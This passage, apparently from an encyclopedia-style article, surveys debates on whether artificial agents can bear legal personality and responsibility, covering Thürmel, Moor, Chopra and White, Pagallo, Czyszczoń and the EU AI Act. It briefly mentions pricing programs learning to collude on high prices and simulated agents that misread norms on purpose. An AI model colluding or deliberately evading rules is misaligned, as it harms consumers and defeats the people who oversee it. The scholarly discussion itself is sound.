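In 2015 Thürmel proposed adapting Moor's classes to her own framework. The first three would be fairly easy to combine with her scale, but the fourth would not, because Moor requires consciousness for it and she grades observable capacities. Catrin Misselhorn similarly argues that machine ethics presupposes a gradual view of agency, and she distinguishes agents by their degrees of intelligence and autonomy.

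### Legal personality and responsibility

An agent that can break a rule or cause harm raises the question of who is responsible. In 2011 Thürmel noted that the legal scholar Lawrence Solum had already asked in 1992 whether artificial agents could be legal persons. In the 2014 paper she reports two later positions.

Samir Chopra and Laurence White argue that artificial agents should in principle be eligible for legal personality. They expect them to be more law-abiding than people, because machines are better at recognising and remembering legal rules. They also think the threat of punishment could deter them, since a program can include it in a cost-benefit calculation. Ugo Pagallo regards legal personhood and constitutional rights for robots as relevant only in the long term. He is more concerned with people who use robots as accomplices and with "artificial greediness".

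Thürmel calls these investigations "very instructive" for comparing human and machine misconduct, but she does not endorse legal personality. Pagallo observes that in some fields intelligence emerges more from the rules of the game than from individual choices. Thürmel concludes only that rational nonhuman agents might acquire both social and asocial intelligence in this way. Pricing programs, for example, could learn to keep prices high together without being told to.

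The prediction that machines would obey the law is open to doubt, because remembering rules well does not help much where the wording is unclear, and Thürmel's own account includes simulated agents that misread norms on purpose. Punishment may also be unnecessary. Moor suggests that robots without full ethical agency would have no rights, so people could repair or reprogram them after a failure.

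Thürmel held in 2015 that no one at that time delegated legal or moral responsibility to technical agents. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is consistent with this view, since it places duties on the organisations that provide or use AI systems and does not make the systems legal persons.

It can still be hard to find the right person or organisation to hold responsible. Czyszczoń describes a "responsibility gap" that arises when a learning system behaves in ways its makers could not predict. He wants lawmakers to keep Moor's classes but also rate each system by its complexity, autonomy and predictability. He also discusses the computer scientist Joanna Bryson's warning that treating machines as agents could shift blame away from their designers. Thürmel's graded vocabulary does not have to shift blame in this way, because the ambulance agent can count as having chosen a route while the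 service that put it to work remains responsible for the delay.
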